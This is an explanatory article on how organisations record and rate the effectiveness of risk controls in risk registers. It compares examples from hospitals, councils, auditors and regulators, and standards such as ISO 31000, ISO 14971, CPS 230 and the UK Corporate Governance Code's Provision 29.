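# How Organisations Record Whether Risk Controls Work: Control Effectiveness Ratings in Risk Registers

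## What does a risk register record about a risk and its controls?

A risk register is a record of the risks an organisation has identified, usually a table with one row per risk. Hospitals, local councils, government departments and project teams keep them, some by choice and some because their sector's rules require it. A row typically describes something that could go wrong, scores how likely and how serious it would be, lists the controls (the measures already in place against it) and names the person responsible for it. Some registers only name the controls, while others also give each one an effectiveness rating, a grade such as "partially effective" for how well it reduces the risk.

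Risk registers have no standard layout. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose risk-management guidelines many public bodies follow, defined a register in 2009 as a "record of information about identified risks". Its current vocabulary, reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), has no entry for the term. Each organisation chooses its own columns, which determine how much a reader can learn about the controls.

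### Building one row

A fictional hospital, Welcome Health, runs through VMIA's *Design, implement and evaluate your controls*, a guide from the Victorian Managed Insurance Authority, which insures public bodies in the Australian state of Victoria. Welcome Health has 175 beds and about 800 staff, and serves some 50,000 people in a rural area. One of its risks, put together from the guide's examples, looks like this:

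| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk event | Disruption to critical services and operations |
| Causes | No access to the building because of inadequate fire prevention; a direct cyber-attack |
| Consequences | Damage to the building or loss of it; the cost of managing a cyber incident; an IT outage |
| Controls against fire | Mandatory fire-safety training; smoke alarms; property insurance |
| Other controls | A business continuity plan; an IT disaster recovery plan; the Essential Eight, a set of Australian government cyber-security measures |
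| Risk owner | Anika, the building manager |
| Control owners | Anika for the training and the alarms; Kim, the insurance manager, for the insurance |

The split into cause, event and consequence is common. The UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the handbook for British public bodies, uses it and warns against recording a consequence as the risk. Such mistakes are easy to make. Welcome Health lists a locked-out building as its first cause, although that would be a result of a fire, and does not list fire as a cause.

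A risk owner is accountable for managing a risk and has the authority to do so. A control owner is accountable for putting a particular control in place and maintaining it. Sometimes one person is both, but Anika owns the disruption risk and does not run the insurance, so she has to rely on Kim to know whether the policy would pay out after a fire. A risk owner may therefore have no first-hand knowledge of a control that the risk's score depends on.

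VMIA words two of the hospital's controls as measurements: the percentage of staff who have completed the training and the percentage of smoke alarms that have passed a test. Real registers sometimes do the same. Swansea Bay University Health Board, in Wales, records in a register entry on infections that compliance with mandatory infection-control training has passed 80%. A training figure like this is evidence that staff attended, but it doesn't show how they behave on a ward or in a fire.

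### What counts as a control

ISO 31000:2018, the ISO guidelines on risk management, define a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The European Union Agency for Railways' *Control*, a glossary entry, reproduces the definition with its two notes. The first makes the category very wide: any process, policy, device or practice can qualify, and so can any other condition or action that affects the risk. Under the second, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Read strictly, the definition alone would make a useless control no control at all, since it modifies nothing. The second note blocks that reading. In the 2022 vocabulary the wording is firmer still, and the "may" has gone: controls "do not always" have the effect that people intend or assume. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is still a control, and still belongs in the row. (The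 text may change again, since ISO's *Risk management* page lists a committee draft of a third edition that will replace the 2018 guidelines.)

In most registers, a treatment is a measure that the organisation plans but has not yet put in place, so it does not yet reduce the risk. ISO uses the word more broadly, for the whole process of modifying a risk. Welcome Health's auditors found that its smoke detectors were an old design with a short battery life. The hospital decided to buy new ones with lithium batteries and entered the purchase in the register as a treatment. The new detectors became a control once staff had installed and tested them.

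VMIA also sorts controls by how they work. Preventive controls, such as fire training, make the event less likely. Detective controls, such as smoke alarms, pick up signs that something has happened or that the risk is changing. Corrective controls, such as insurance or a recovery plan, reduce the damage afterwards. The Orange Book adds directive controls, which give people instructions.

A bow-tie diagram shows the same information as a picture. The event sits in the middle, with lines running in from its causes on the left and out to its consequences on the right. The analyst marks each control on the line it interrupts. In the hospital's diagram, fire training would sit on the line from fire but not on the line from a cyber-attack. A table that lists all the controls in one cell loses this distinction. The diagram also shows that a control's role depends on which event is in the middle.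 A smoke alarm responds to a fire that has already started, but if the event is "disruption to critical services", the alarm acts before the event and makes disruption less likely by catching the fire early.

### The risk before and after controls

Many registers score each risk twice, first as inherent risk, the level with no controls, and then as residual risk, the level that remains with the existing controls. ISO's vocabulary defines only residual risk. The UK government's *The Orange Book* (2004), an earlier edition of the handbook, defines both and illustrates them with a journey to an important meeting. The risk of missing the train starts at high impact and high likelihood. The control is to catch an earlier train than necessary, which reduces the likelihood to low. A second risk, severe weather that stops the trains, has the entry "Cannot control", and its scores do not change.

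The lower score assumes that the controls work, because the 2004 glossary defines residual risk as the exposure left after action, "making the assumption that the action is effective". The sample register lists the controls in place but has no column for whether they work, so the row will still show a low likelihood even if the traveller habitually oversleeps. UK Government Security's *Responding to and mitigating security risks* describes the same dependence for digital services, where some risk always remains, along with "a reliance on controls being correctly implemented and maintained".

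Organisations do not agree on which measures the residual score should count. ProtectUK, a British police service that advises on security risks, tells its readers to base the score on the controls and further actions they have "planned and implemented". A score that includes plans describes the risk as it would be after changes that may never be carried out. A reader who does not know which measures the organisation counted cannot tell how much of the drop from inherent to residual risk has happened yet.

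In some registers, a risk's residual score is the same as its inherent score. ESNEFT's *Board Assurance Framework (BAF)* (2026) is the strategic risk register of East Suffolk and North Essex NHS Foundation Trust, an English hospital group. Its row on financial sustainability lists eight controls, including annual budget setting, internal audit and benchmarking, and states that all appropriate controls are in place. The inherent and residual scores are both 16 (impact 4 times likelihood 4). By the definitions of these scores, the eight controls have made no measurable difference. That may be accurate, given how much of a hospital's budget depends on national decisions, or the effect may be too small to show on a scale of whole numbers. In the next row, on money for buildings and equipment, the score falls from 12 to 9. Neither row shows the effect of each control separately.

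The residual score matters because the organisation compares it with its risk tolerance, the level of that risk it has decided to accept. ISO describes tolerance as a readiness to bear the *residual* risk. So when a manager reports that a risk is within tolerance, the report relies on the assumption that the controls work. If they do not, the true level of risk is nearer to the inherent score, and a reader could not tell this from the row.

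### Two ways for a control to fail

A control's design is effective if the control would reduce the risk when operated as intended. Its operation is effective if it has operated as intended over a period. Smoke alarms in every ward are well designed as a control, but they are not operating if their batteries are dead. A single working alarm at the far end of the car park operates as intended but is badly designed as a control. When Kim, a new employee, checks whether the hospital's insurance policy covers fire-safety equipment at one of its properties, she is checking the policy's design, because only a claim would test its operation.

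Auditors assess the design of controls separately from their operation. PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived standard of the United States audit regulator, allows an examination of design alone, with no assertion about whether the controls operate. The *Internal Audit Progress Report* of Rushcliffe Borough Council, an English local authority, includes a review of health and safety linked to an entry in the council's risk register. The auditors graded design "Substantial" and effectiveness "Moderate". A register with a single rating column would have to combine those grades, and readers could not tell that the procedures were better than the practice.

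### What real registers hold

The Australian National Audit Office, or ANAO, audits the federal government and publishes the framework by which it manages its own risks. The framework for 2025–27 lists the fields of the office's enterprise risk register:

- the risk, its category and its causes
- the controls and the control owner
- ratings for likelihood, consequence and overall risk
- the risk tolerance, and whether the office accepts the risk
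- where necessary, a mitigation plan and its owner

The list has no field for whether the controls are effective, so someone with only the register would have to look elsewhere for that information. The office analyses effectiveness using a supporting set of "Risk Analysis Tools", which also includes the scales for likelihood and consequence. Risk owners must provide assurance that controls are effective, and the executive board reviews how well the controls have been implemented.

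The published register contains even less. The January 2026 version has eight risks and six columns: a number, the risk, its category, its rating, the tolerance and whether the office accepts it. It does not list causes, controls or control owners. Four of the eight risks are rated above their tolerance, and the office has accepted all four. One is the risk of issuing an incorrect or poorly supported audit opinion, which the office rates medium against a low tolerance. Under the framework, the executive board must consider each of these risks and, if it accepts one, record the agreement and the treatment in its minutes, so the reasons are there rather than in the register.

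The previous edition, ANAO's *Risk Management Framework 2022–24*, rated the risk of an incorrect opinion as high. That rating has since fallen, perhaps because the office introduced a better control, found that an old one worked better than it had thought, or changed its view of the likelihood. Over the same period, the risk to its capacity for independent reporting rose from low to medium. Readers cannot link either change to a control using the published tables.

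The Shire of Cunderdin, a small council in Western Australia, records much more detail. Its *Quarterly Risk Management Report* (2022) has a sheet on the risk of losing or mishandling documents, which lists 18 controls with columns for each one's type, date, rating and owner. Eight controls are rated "Effective", five are "Adequate" and five are "Not Rated". The unrated controls include both of the detective controls, which would reveal a failure in the rest. The council still rates the controls "Adequate" overall.

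The council rated its document disaster recovery plan "Adequate" and entered "In Progress" in the date column. Further down the sheet, it listed creating that same plan as an action due in December 2022, so it had rated a planned treatment as if it were an existing control. The date column mixes months, including one that was still in the future, with words such as "Daily" and "Ongoing", so its entries cannot all be dates of tests.

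Health services in the United Kingdom often take a different approach and list assurances beside the controls. An assurance is information that gives a board confidence in a control. The South Eastern Health and Social Care Trust's *BAF Briefing Paper*, from Northern Ireland, explains that this pairing lets the board assess how effective its risk management is and spot gaps. Its usefulness depends largely on what staff write as the assurance. In the estates risk that ESNEFT (2026) updated in February, one control is a comprehensive asset register, and its assurance describes the committees that receive reports about it but omits the reports' findings. The entry under gaps in control is "None documented", which could mean that staff looked and found none or that nobody wrote any down. A template from Sandwell and West Birmingham NHS Trust (2024) is more demanding because staff must mark each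 assurance about the controls' effectiveness as positive or negative.

Swansea Bay University Health Board's *Strategic Risk Register* (2026) records the level of risk separately from the level of assurance. Health inequity and the quality of patient care both score 16, but overall assurance is "Moderate" for the first and "Good" for the second, a difference a board would miss if it saw only the scores.

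### Where the evidence sits

Evidence about a control can be in the register itself, as at Cunderdin, but a row has little space and the same control often applies to several risks. Larger organisations may therefore keep a control library, a central list with one entry per control. VMIA's specimen lists each control's identification number, description, associated risk event, type and owner. It also has columns for effectiveness and "last tested date", which the ANAO's list of fields lacks. The standard in the smoke alarm entry is that more than 90% of alarms should have been tested and fully effective, and the last test date is 3 April 2024. The insurance entry has the same date, along with the policy's $3.2 billion limit and $100,000 deductible.

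The test files that support the library contain the material that somebody examined. For Welcome Health, these would include the attendance registers from fire training, the results for individual alarms and the insurance policy. A reader can see from a date in the library that a test took place and how long ago, but needs the file to find out how many alarms the tester checked, in which buildings, and what happened to the ones that failed.

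The three records can become inconsistent. The register may still show a low residual risk after a control has been downgraded in the library, and the library may show a recent date for a test whose file is nearly empty. Many readers, including board members and the public, see only the register, and sometimes only an extract from it. An organisation can fill in every field on the ANAO's list and name an owner for each control without showing whether any of those controls works. Whether that is good enough depends first on what the risk-management standards require.

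## Do risk-management standards require evidence that controls work?

Under most general risk-management standards, organisations should consider whether their controls work, but they don't have to test the controls and keep the results. Stricter requirements mostly apply to one sector, such as medical devices or banking. Even these rarely cover the layout of a risk register, so an organisation can have good evidence about a control without showing any of it beside the risk in the register.

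Whether a standard requires evidence that controls work, or only recommends it, depends largely on the verb. In ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, "shall" marks what an organisation has to do to comply, while "should" marks a recommendation. A manufacturer is bound by a "shall" only if a law, a regulator or a contract obliges it to follow the standard. By contrast, a "must" in a government policy or a financial regulator's rules can bind an organisation directly.

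A team can follow an instruction to consider whether its controls are effective by discussing them in a meeting. If the instruction is to test the controls, the team has to produce a result, and if the team must also keep that result, someone else can check it later.

### Guidance on considering effectiveness

ISO 31000:2018 recommends, but does not require, that analysts consider how effective existing controls are, along with the likelihood of events, the size of their consequences and several other factors. It also recommends ongoing monitoring, periodic review and a record of the risk that remains after treatment. It does not set a rating scale, a testing method or a maximum interval between reviews. A hospital could follow it by rating the effectiveness of its smoke alarms from memory, as long as staff had considered whether the alarms worked.

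IEC 31010:2019, a companion guide to assessment techniques from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, comes closer to requiring evidence. It recommends that analysts consider whether a control is in place, can operate as intended and achieves the expected result. Where possible, they should also validate their assumptions about its effect and reliability, especially if they assume it makes a large difference. That emphasis makes sense because a mistake about such a control distorts the residual score the most. However, this is only a recommendation, and "where possible" allows an analyst who has no data to skip the validation.

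The current Orange Book includes the effectiveness of existing controls in a similar list of factors. It has more force than ISO 31000 because British government bodies must apply its main principles or explain why they have not. But it sets no test or testing interval for individual controls, so a department could comply even if its ratings rested on judgement alone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a register template for cyber-security risks in its IR 8286 series. Each row describes a risk and gives its current likelihood and impact, the response and its cost, an owner and a status. The template has no column for whether the response works. NIST publishes detailed procedures for testing security controls, but in separate documents, so users of the template have to link the two themselves. In February 2025 NIST released draft revisions of the series,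 mainly to match the latest version of its Cybersecurity Framework.

### Evidence about the system or about each control

The best-known framework for internal control comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies. Under the 2013 edition, internal control has five components, including risk assessment and monitoring, and is effective only if all five are "present and functioning", which roughly matches the distinction between design and operation. Management checks this through continuous evaluations, separate evaluations or both, and decides how thorough and frequent they are. The framework is voluntary, but many companies listed in the United States use it to meet federal rules on financial reporting controls.

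ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the standard for managing information security, requires more records. An organisation seeking certification must produce a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs, why it included each one and whether it has implemented them. It must decide what to monitor and measure, how and when to do so, and who will do it, and it must keep the results as evidence. It must also conduct internal audits at planned intervals, and risk owners must accept the residual risks.

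However, the duty to evaluate effectiveness applies to the management system as a whole, and the organisation chooses which controls to measure. A certified company may therefore have recent figures for its backups but only a "yes" under implementation for its staff vetting. A customer who sees only the certificate will not know which controls were measured.

### Two separate checks for medical devices

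ISO 14971 is more exact. It requires a manufacturer to implement its risk control measures, verify that it has implemented them and verify that they are effective. ISO's guide to the standard, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), treats the two verifications as distinct, and the risk management plan must specify how the manufacturer will carry out each.

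Suppose a device relies on a fuse to cut the current when something goes wrong. An engineer can verify implementation from the design documents, which show a fuse in the circuit. But the guide mentions that a designer may have specified the wrong rating, in which case the fuse will not prevent the hazard. The device would still match its documents, so somebody would have to test the fuse, or the whole device, to discover the mistake.

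The requirement covers every measure, including warnings and instructions. The guide describes a single-use device whose makers warned users not to reuse it. Usability tests showed that users would know the correct use and understand the danger, but that some were likely to ignore the warning and reuse the device deliberately. The manufacturer then has to assess the risk from reuse against its criteria and may need a control that does not depend on people following advice. A register entry that rated the warning "effective" because users understood it would have hidden the risk that some would reuse the device anyway.

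Controls can also interfere with each other, so the guide recommends verifying them in combination as well as singly. For example, staff may be unable to follow both an instruction never to leave an unconscious patient unattended on an X-ray table and an instruction to stand behind a protective screen during the exposure, even though each is reasonable by itself.

ISO 14971 comes closest of the instruments here to a register row with its evidence attached. The manufacturer must be able to trace each hazard to its risk analysis, its risk evaluation, the implementation and verification of its controls, and the judgement on the residual risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls the risk management file a "logical construct", so the documents can be kept in different places as long as an index points to each one. Such an index is practical when a register row has too little space for the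 evidence, because a reader can follow it from the hazard to the test of the control.

The guide acknowledges that the evidence has limits. Parts of a cochlear implant are meant to stay in the patient for life, and no manufacturer can practically validate decades of reliability before selling one. The manufacturer can run accelerated tests for particular faults, but must then weigh the remaining uncertainty against the benefit to the patient. After launch, it must keep collecting information about the device in use, including complaints and reports of harm.

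ISO confirmed ISO 14971 in March 2025 without issuing a new edition. The standard's legal status varies by country. In the United States, a new rule on device makers' quality systems took effect on 2 February 2026. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices there, the rule incorporates ISO 13485, a quality management standard, and the vocabulary clause of ISO 9000, so it does not incorporate ISO 14971. Even so, risk management drew more written observations than any other area in the first two months of inspections under the rule, according to RAPS's *MedCon* (2026), a conference report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

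### A compulsory review in Canberra, an optional test in Victoria

The fifth element of Australia's Commonwealth Risk Management Policy, whose current version took effect on 1 January 2023, covers controls. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, the official guide to the policy, states the binding requirement that "The effectiveness of controls must be periodically reviewed." It then recommends that controls be proportionate to the risk and that each have a designated owner who regularly reports on its implementation, testing and effectiveness. The policy therefore requires a review but not a test or a named owner. It binds departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, and government bodies with their own legal identity are only encouraged to follow it.

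"Periodically" is not defined, but the Australian Department of Finance suggests more frequent reviews for severe risks, for risks the organisation has little appetite for, and after changes such as a new IT system or turnover among control owners.

The policy binds the ANAO, but the lack of an effectiveness field in its risk register is not a breach, because Element 5 governs the review, not the register. An organisation can apparently meet the requirement better without a register. *Element 5*, an Australian Department of Finance information sheet for officials, describes how the Australian Financial Security Authority, which runs the country's personal insolvency system, abolished its registers. Staff had complained that the system was needlessly complex and duplicated the same controls across several registers. The agency replaced them with bow-tie diagrams and a profile for each critical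 control, and the control's owner has to find objective evidence of whether it works.

The same information sheet warns that a rating based on someone's "best guess" is usually inaccurate, and recommends regular testing with documented evidence. It also says that reading policy documents or interviewing staff gives little assurance on its own. But a body that did only this could still claim to have met the policy's requirement to review its controls.

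The government does not seem to expect every federal body to reach the recommended standard. Its insurance fund, Comcover, grades these bodies on a scale from 1 to 5. Comcover's *Risk Management Capability Maturity Model* (2025) first includes a regular and independent process for assessing the design and effectiveness of controls at level 4, and only for critical business processes. Comcover also tells bodies that not all should aim for the top level, since each has to weigh the benefit against the investment.

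Victoria's state framework is less demanding, because it describes effectiveness testing in its good-practice guidance but does not require it, according to VMIA. VMIA adds that testing may be more suitable for organisations with stable controls, mature risk management and the resources to do it. Its advice on stability differs from the federal guide, which treats recent change as a reason to review controls sooner. VMIA has a practical point, because a test result soon goes out of date if the organisation keeps changing the control. But a new system or manager may also have broken a control that used to work, and an organisation that waits for things to settle before testing may not find out until then.

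### A legal duty to test

Australian banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds must test their controls. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (APRA, 2026) requires each firm to "regularly monitor, review and test controls for design and operating effectiveness". The frequency must match the materiality of the risk, and senior management must receive the results. The standard took effect on 1 July 2025 (APRA, 2025), and an amended version has applied since 1 July 2026. The amendments exempt firms from some contract terms with unusual service providers, such as central banks, but leave the sentence on testing unchanged.

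Firms must also correct control gaps in good time and deal with the root causes of material weaknesses. Until a firm has fixed a control gap, weakness or failure, it must include it in its operational risk profile, which is its overall assessment of its operational risks. A bank that downgrades a control in its library, for example, must also include the failure in the profile that its board sees. Incidents and near misses count as evidence too. If a payment check passed its test in March but let a fraud through in April, the bank must take the fraud into account when it next assesses the check.

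APRA can respond to material weaknesses, even before they cause a loss, by ordering an independent review, setting conditions on a firm's licence or requiring it to hold more capital. APRA's accompanying *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) explains that banks and insurers with such weaknesses would generally hold extra capital until they have fixed them.

However, CPS 230 does not require a residual risk score, or a rating and named owner for each control. The guide covers some of these gaps, but is not enforceable. It advises firms to record inherent and residual ratings, list and assess their controls, and use testers who are independent of the people running the controls. APRA's *CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2024), the previous edition, also suggested recording the rationale behind each effectiveness assessment. This helps later readers tell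 whether an "effective" rating was based on a sample of transactions or a conversation with the manager.

### A public declaration with private evidence

Under CPS 230, test results go to senior management, and the board gets regular updates on the firm's risk profile. In Britain, listed companies will soon publish a conclusion about their controls, but not most of the evidence for it.

The change comes from Provision 29 of the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), written by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The code covers London-listed companies in the commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds categories, wherever they are incorporated, and they must comply with each provision or explain why they have not. Provision 29 applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, so the first declarations will appear in 2027.

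The board should review the company's risk management and internal control framework at least once a year, covering all material controls. The annual report should describe the review and include "a declaration of effectiveness of the material controls as at the balance sheet date", as quoted in the FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026). The board should also describe any material control that did not operate effectively at that date, and what the company has done or plans to do about it.

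Each board decides which of its controls are material. Most companies seem to have settled on between 30 and 50, according to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, published in January 2026. The FRC does not expect companies to list these controls or describe the tests, and thinks two pages will usually be enough. External assurance is optional. The company's auditor must read the declaration and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts or the audit's findings, but the FRC states that the auditor does not have to test the controls behind it.

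The declaration covers only the last day of the financial year, so it gives investors much less assurance than evidence that the controls worked all year would. Suppose a company's check on supplier payments fails in January and nobody repairs it until early December. If the financial year ends on 31 December, the board can declare its material controls effective and need not mention the failure, unless the problem became public.

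Still, many companies have been publishing even less. In a 2023 sample of 100, the FRC found that 84 reported carrying out a review of effectiveness and 69 reported on effectiveness itself, so at least 15 disclosed a review but not its findings. Only 27 covered all their material controls. Under the new provision, every board should report on whether its controls are effective. More than half of the companies sampled in FRC (2025) already mentioned the provision.

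### The instruments side by side

The table covers what each instrument asks for. Where a feature appears only in guidance, the entry says so.

| Instrument | Risk paired with control | Rating | Evidence | Test frequency | Named owner | Residual risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000:2018 | Analysis should consider existing controls | No scale | Should document outcomes | No interval | Risk owner | Should document it | Guidance |
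| IEC 31010:2019 | Analysis should cover how each control modifies the risk | No scale | Should validate assumptions where possible | No interval | Not specified | Depends on the technique | Guidance |
| COSO (2013) | Controls chosen to reduce risks | Components present and functioning, or not | Continuous or separate evaluations | Management decides | Accountability for duties, not an owner per control | Reduced to an acceptable level | Voluntary |
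| NIST IR 8286 | Risk and response share a row | None for controls | No field in the template | No interval | Risk owner | Current exposure only | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Control list follows from risk treatment | No scale | Must keep monitoring and audit results | Organisation sets the intervals | Risk owner | Risk owner must accept it | Voluntary, with certification |
| Orange Book | Analysis should consider existing controls | No scale | No set test | No interval | Risk owner | Compared with risk appetite | Comply or explain |
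| ISO 14971:2019 | Traceable for every hazard | No scale for controls | Must verify implementation and effectiveness separately | Before release, then monitoring in use | Plan assigns responsibilities | Must evaluate it | Depends on the country |
| Commonwealth policy, Element 5 | In guidance | In guidance | Must review; documented tests in guidance | "Periodically" | Should have one per control | In guidance | Binding on core federal bodies |
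| Victorian framework | In guidance | In guidance | Testing is good practice | No interval | In guidance | In guidance | Testing is optional |
| CPS 230 (2026) | Must document risks and controls for critical operations | None required | Must test design and operation and report results | Regular, according to materiality | Not for each control | In guidance | Law |
| Provision 29 | Not in the annual report | Effective or not at year-end | Board decides what it needs | Review at least once a year | Board makes the declaration | Not in the declaration | Comply or explain |

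None of the eleven standards sets a grading scale that every organisation must use for individual controls. More of them include owners, but usually for the risk rather than for each control. ISO 14971 and CPS 230 have the strongest requirements for evidence, but neither requires an effectiveness rating. An organisation can therefore test its controls thoroughly without having a rating column in its risk register, or fill in a rating column without doing any tests.

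### Why general standards fix no scale or interval

ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018) offers a common approach for any organisation, any type of risk and decisions at every level. No single interval for checking controls would suit all of these. A bank may need to check a payment control every day, while a hospital might reasonably review its insurance policy once a year. If ISO required an annual test of every control, the bank could treat that minimum as enough, and the hospital would waste money on tests from which it learned little. Similarly, the FRC does not set a control framework for British companies because each company's framework depends on its size, complexity and maturity.

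A fixed scale would be awkward for similar reasons. A manufacturer can count how often a smoke alarm fails to sound. It is much harder to judge whether a code of conduct reduces fraud, and a five-level scale could make that judgement look more precise than it is.

The main drawback of this freedom is that nobody can safely compare ratings across organisations. One council's "Adequate" may be another's "Partially effective", so a minister or insurer who adds up the ratings will get a meaningless total. The people given this freedom also pay for the tests and may not welcome the results. "Periodic" could mean a monthly check with evidence kept on file or a discussion every three years.

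Some of the stricter instruments reduce this drawback by making organisations commit themselves in advance. ISO 14971 lets each manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, but the manufacturer must put its criteria in the risk management plan. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says the criteria should be set before the assessment because the results could otherwise influence them. Similarly, under ISO/IEC 27001, an auditor can compare what the organisation planned to measure with what it measured. CPS 230 lets each firm decide how often to run most tests, subject to challenge by the regulator, but requires every firm to exercise its business continuity plan at least once a year.

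General standards could apply this approach to ratings without dictating a scale. They would only need to require each organisation to define its grades and testing intervals before assessing any controls, and to publish those definitions wherever it publishes the ratings.

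## How is a control rated, and how does the rating change the recorded risk?

An organisation that rates its controls must choose a scale and decide how each grade changes the risk's score. Neither step has a standard method, and the same risk can be within tolerance under one reasonable method and above it under another.

### What the grades describe

VMIA offers two sample scales, one with five levels and one with three. The descriptions in the five-level scale mix the design of the controls, their operation and management's confidence in them:

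| Level | Design | Operation | Management's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully effective | Suits the risk and addresses root causes | Needs only review and monitoring | Believes the controls are always effective and reliable |
| Substantially effective | Mostly correct | Mostly effective, with some work to do | May have doubts about operation |
| Partially effective | Largely correct, or partly wrong | Weak if the design is largely correct; good for the well-designed controls if the rest are wrong | Not mentioned |
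| Largely ineffective | May miss root causes | May not work at all effectively | Not mentioned |
| None or totally ineffective | May be poor | May be very limited | None |

A single level can cover very different situations, because a control can be strong in one column and weak in another. "Partially effective" can describe a good set of controls that staff operate badly, where the remedy is better supervision. It can also describe a set that staff operate well but that includes controls that do nothing about the causes of the risk, in which case the organisation needs different controls.

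A manager's confidence in a control is a poor guide to whether it works. Doubts about reliability are enough to lower a set of controls from "fully" to "substantially effective", even if nothing has failed. But a manager who has never examined a control closely may have no doubts about it, and could rate it higher than a manager who tested theirs and found a few faults.

On the three-level scale, a control is "effective" if it removes the source of the risk or addresses it reliably, and in the second case it must also be well documented and consistently used. A control that staff test infrequently is "partially effective". A smoke alarm that works perfectly could therefore be rated "partially effective" because it is rarely tested, which confuses how well the alarm works with how much evidence there is that it works. Inconsistent use appears in the descriptions of both "partially effective"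 and "ineffective", so two people could rate the same lapse differently.

Both scales also emphasise root causes, which suits preventive controls better than corrective ones. Insurance cannot address the cause of a fire, so the hospital's policy would not literally meet the top description on either scale, even if it paid every claim in full.

Other scales have different gaps. *Risk and Control Self Assessment*, a guide from the Institute of Operational Risk, a British professional body, grades controls as "substantial", "adequate" or "requires improvement". The two lower grades mention only flaws in operation, so a control that is well run but wrongly designed has no obvious grade. The guide also recommends an even number of options in questionnaires, so that people can't choose a middle one, though its sample scale for controls has three.

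Organisations can reduce the guesswork by writing separate thresholds for each control. Paladin Risk's *Risk Tip #2*, an article from an Australian consultancy, does this for wharf maintenance. The programme is "effective" if staff complete 100% of routine tasks on time, "mostly effective" at 80–99%, "partially effective" at 50–79% and "not effective" below that. Two people with the same figures should reach the same grade. However, the thresholds measure whether staff follow the schedule, so the wharf could still collapse if the schedule left out a rusting part.

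### The hospital's two ratings for fire training

Welcome Health uses the three-level scale. When Anika, the building manager, checked the attendance registers, she found that about 80 people, or 10% of staff, had not completed the mandatory fire training. She also found that the procurement checklist did not prompt anyone to review the insurance when the hospital bought or leased property, so she rated the controls "partially effective" based on both findings. She then added two treatments to the register: a process for following up untrained staff and a new line in the checklist.

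Her rating is reasonable, but it combines two controls whose faults are unrelated. It also leaves out who the 80 people are. If they are spread across the hospital, every ward probably has somebody who knows what to do in a fire, but if they are most of the night shift, some wards may have nobody who does.

The sample control library in VMIA's guide rates the same control differently, as "ineffective". Its target is for more than 80% of staff to have completed the training, so the 90% in Anika's check would meet the target. The library does not record the test result, which may have been a much lower figure or a finding that trained staff still didn't know where the exits were. VMIA may not have meant its two examples to match, but a real hospital could easily end up with the same contradiction if two people filled in the two records.

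The library also seems to mix the scales. It rates the smoke alarms "fully effective", a grade found only on the five-level scale, and the training "ineffective", found only on the three-level scale. The insurance is rated "partially effective", which is on both scales but is described differently on each. Adding a column for the test result next to the target, and noting which scale applies, would clear up most of this.

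### Grading design and operation separately

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Control effectiveness*, a guide to rating the controls on a bow-tie diagram, defines effectiveness as adequacy multiplied by reliability. Adequacy is how well a control's design suits a particular threat, and reliability is how dependably the control works when needed. A handheld fire extinguisher may be adequate for a small fire in an aircraft's galley but is of little use against a large fuel fire, however well the crew maintains it.

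Adequacy therefore depends on both the control and the risk, so an organisation can't safely copy an adequacy rating from one row of a register to another. UNFPA, the United Nations population agency, rates each control once on a three-point scale and shows the same rating wherever the control appears against another risk. This saves work and keeps the entries consistent, but an extinguisher with a good rating for galley fires would keep that rating for fuel fires. An organisation that graded design and operation separately could reuse the operation grade, which is more likely to hold across risks, and judge the design again for each risk.

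The organisation then needs a rule for combining the two grades. If both parts are proportions, it can multiply them, as in the aviation formula. Suppose alarms cover 80% of the hospital's rooms and 80% of the alarms work. If the faulty alarms are spread evenly, working alarms protect 64% of the rooms. Rushcliffe's auditors instead graded in words, giving "Substantial" for design and "Moderate" for effectiveness. An organisation can't multiply grades like these, so it needs a grid with a result for each pair.

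The simplest grid takes the lower of the two grades. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), a method for assessing drone flights written by a group of aviation authorities, uses this rule, although it doesn't apply it to design and operation. It grades each safety measure for integrity, which is how well the measure reduces the risk, and for assurance, which is how certain that is. The result is the measure's robustness:

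| | Low assurance | Medium assurance | High assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low integrity | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium integrity | Low | Medium | Medium |
| High integrity | Low | Medium | High |

For low assurance, the drone operator only has to declare that the measure is good enough, although the authority may ask for the evidence. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, typically from tests or past flights. For high assurance, a competent third party must have verified the measure. (The method's annexes set more specific criteria for particular measures, which take precedence.)

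Robustness then determines how far the measure lowers the risk. JARUS rates the risk to people on the ground on a scale from 1 to 10, where each step down is usually about a 90% reduction. A measure that softens the drone's impact, such as a parachute, lowers the rating by nothing at low robustness, one step at medium and two at high. An excellent parachute therefore does not lower the recorded risk if the only evidence for it is the operator's word. Few of the registers described so far link the score to the strength of the evidence in this way. A hospital that adopted the rule would not lower its recorded fire risk on the basis of alarms that nobody had tested.

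The method also limits the total credit for measures that reduce the number of people below the drone. Together, these measures cannot lower the risk below that of flying over an area closed to the public. A formula that takes a percentage off the score for every control has no such limit.

### One grade for several controls

Most of the risk databases Paladin Risk reviewed had one free-text field for listing controls and, usually, another for their effectiveness. A company might list six or more controls and give the whole list a single rating.

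An example in VMIA's guide shows how a single rating for several controls can hide a weak one. An organisation has three controls for the risk that somebody gets into its confidential files: a firewall, a crisis management plan and an IT disaster recovery plan. The firewall is "ineffective" because a manager put off an update until the next financial year, and the two plans are "adequate". A single rating based on the majority would be "adequate", even though only the firewall keeps intruders out and the plans help the organisation recover afterwards. Because VMIA rates the three separately, a reader can see why the likelihood of a breach is still high.

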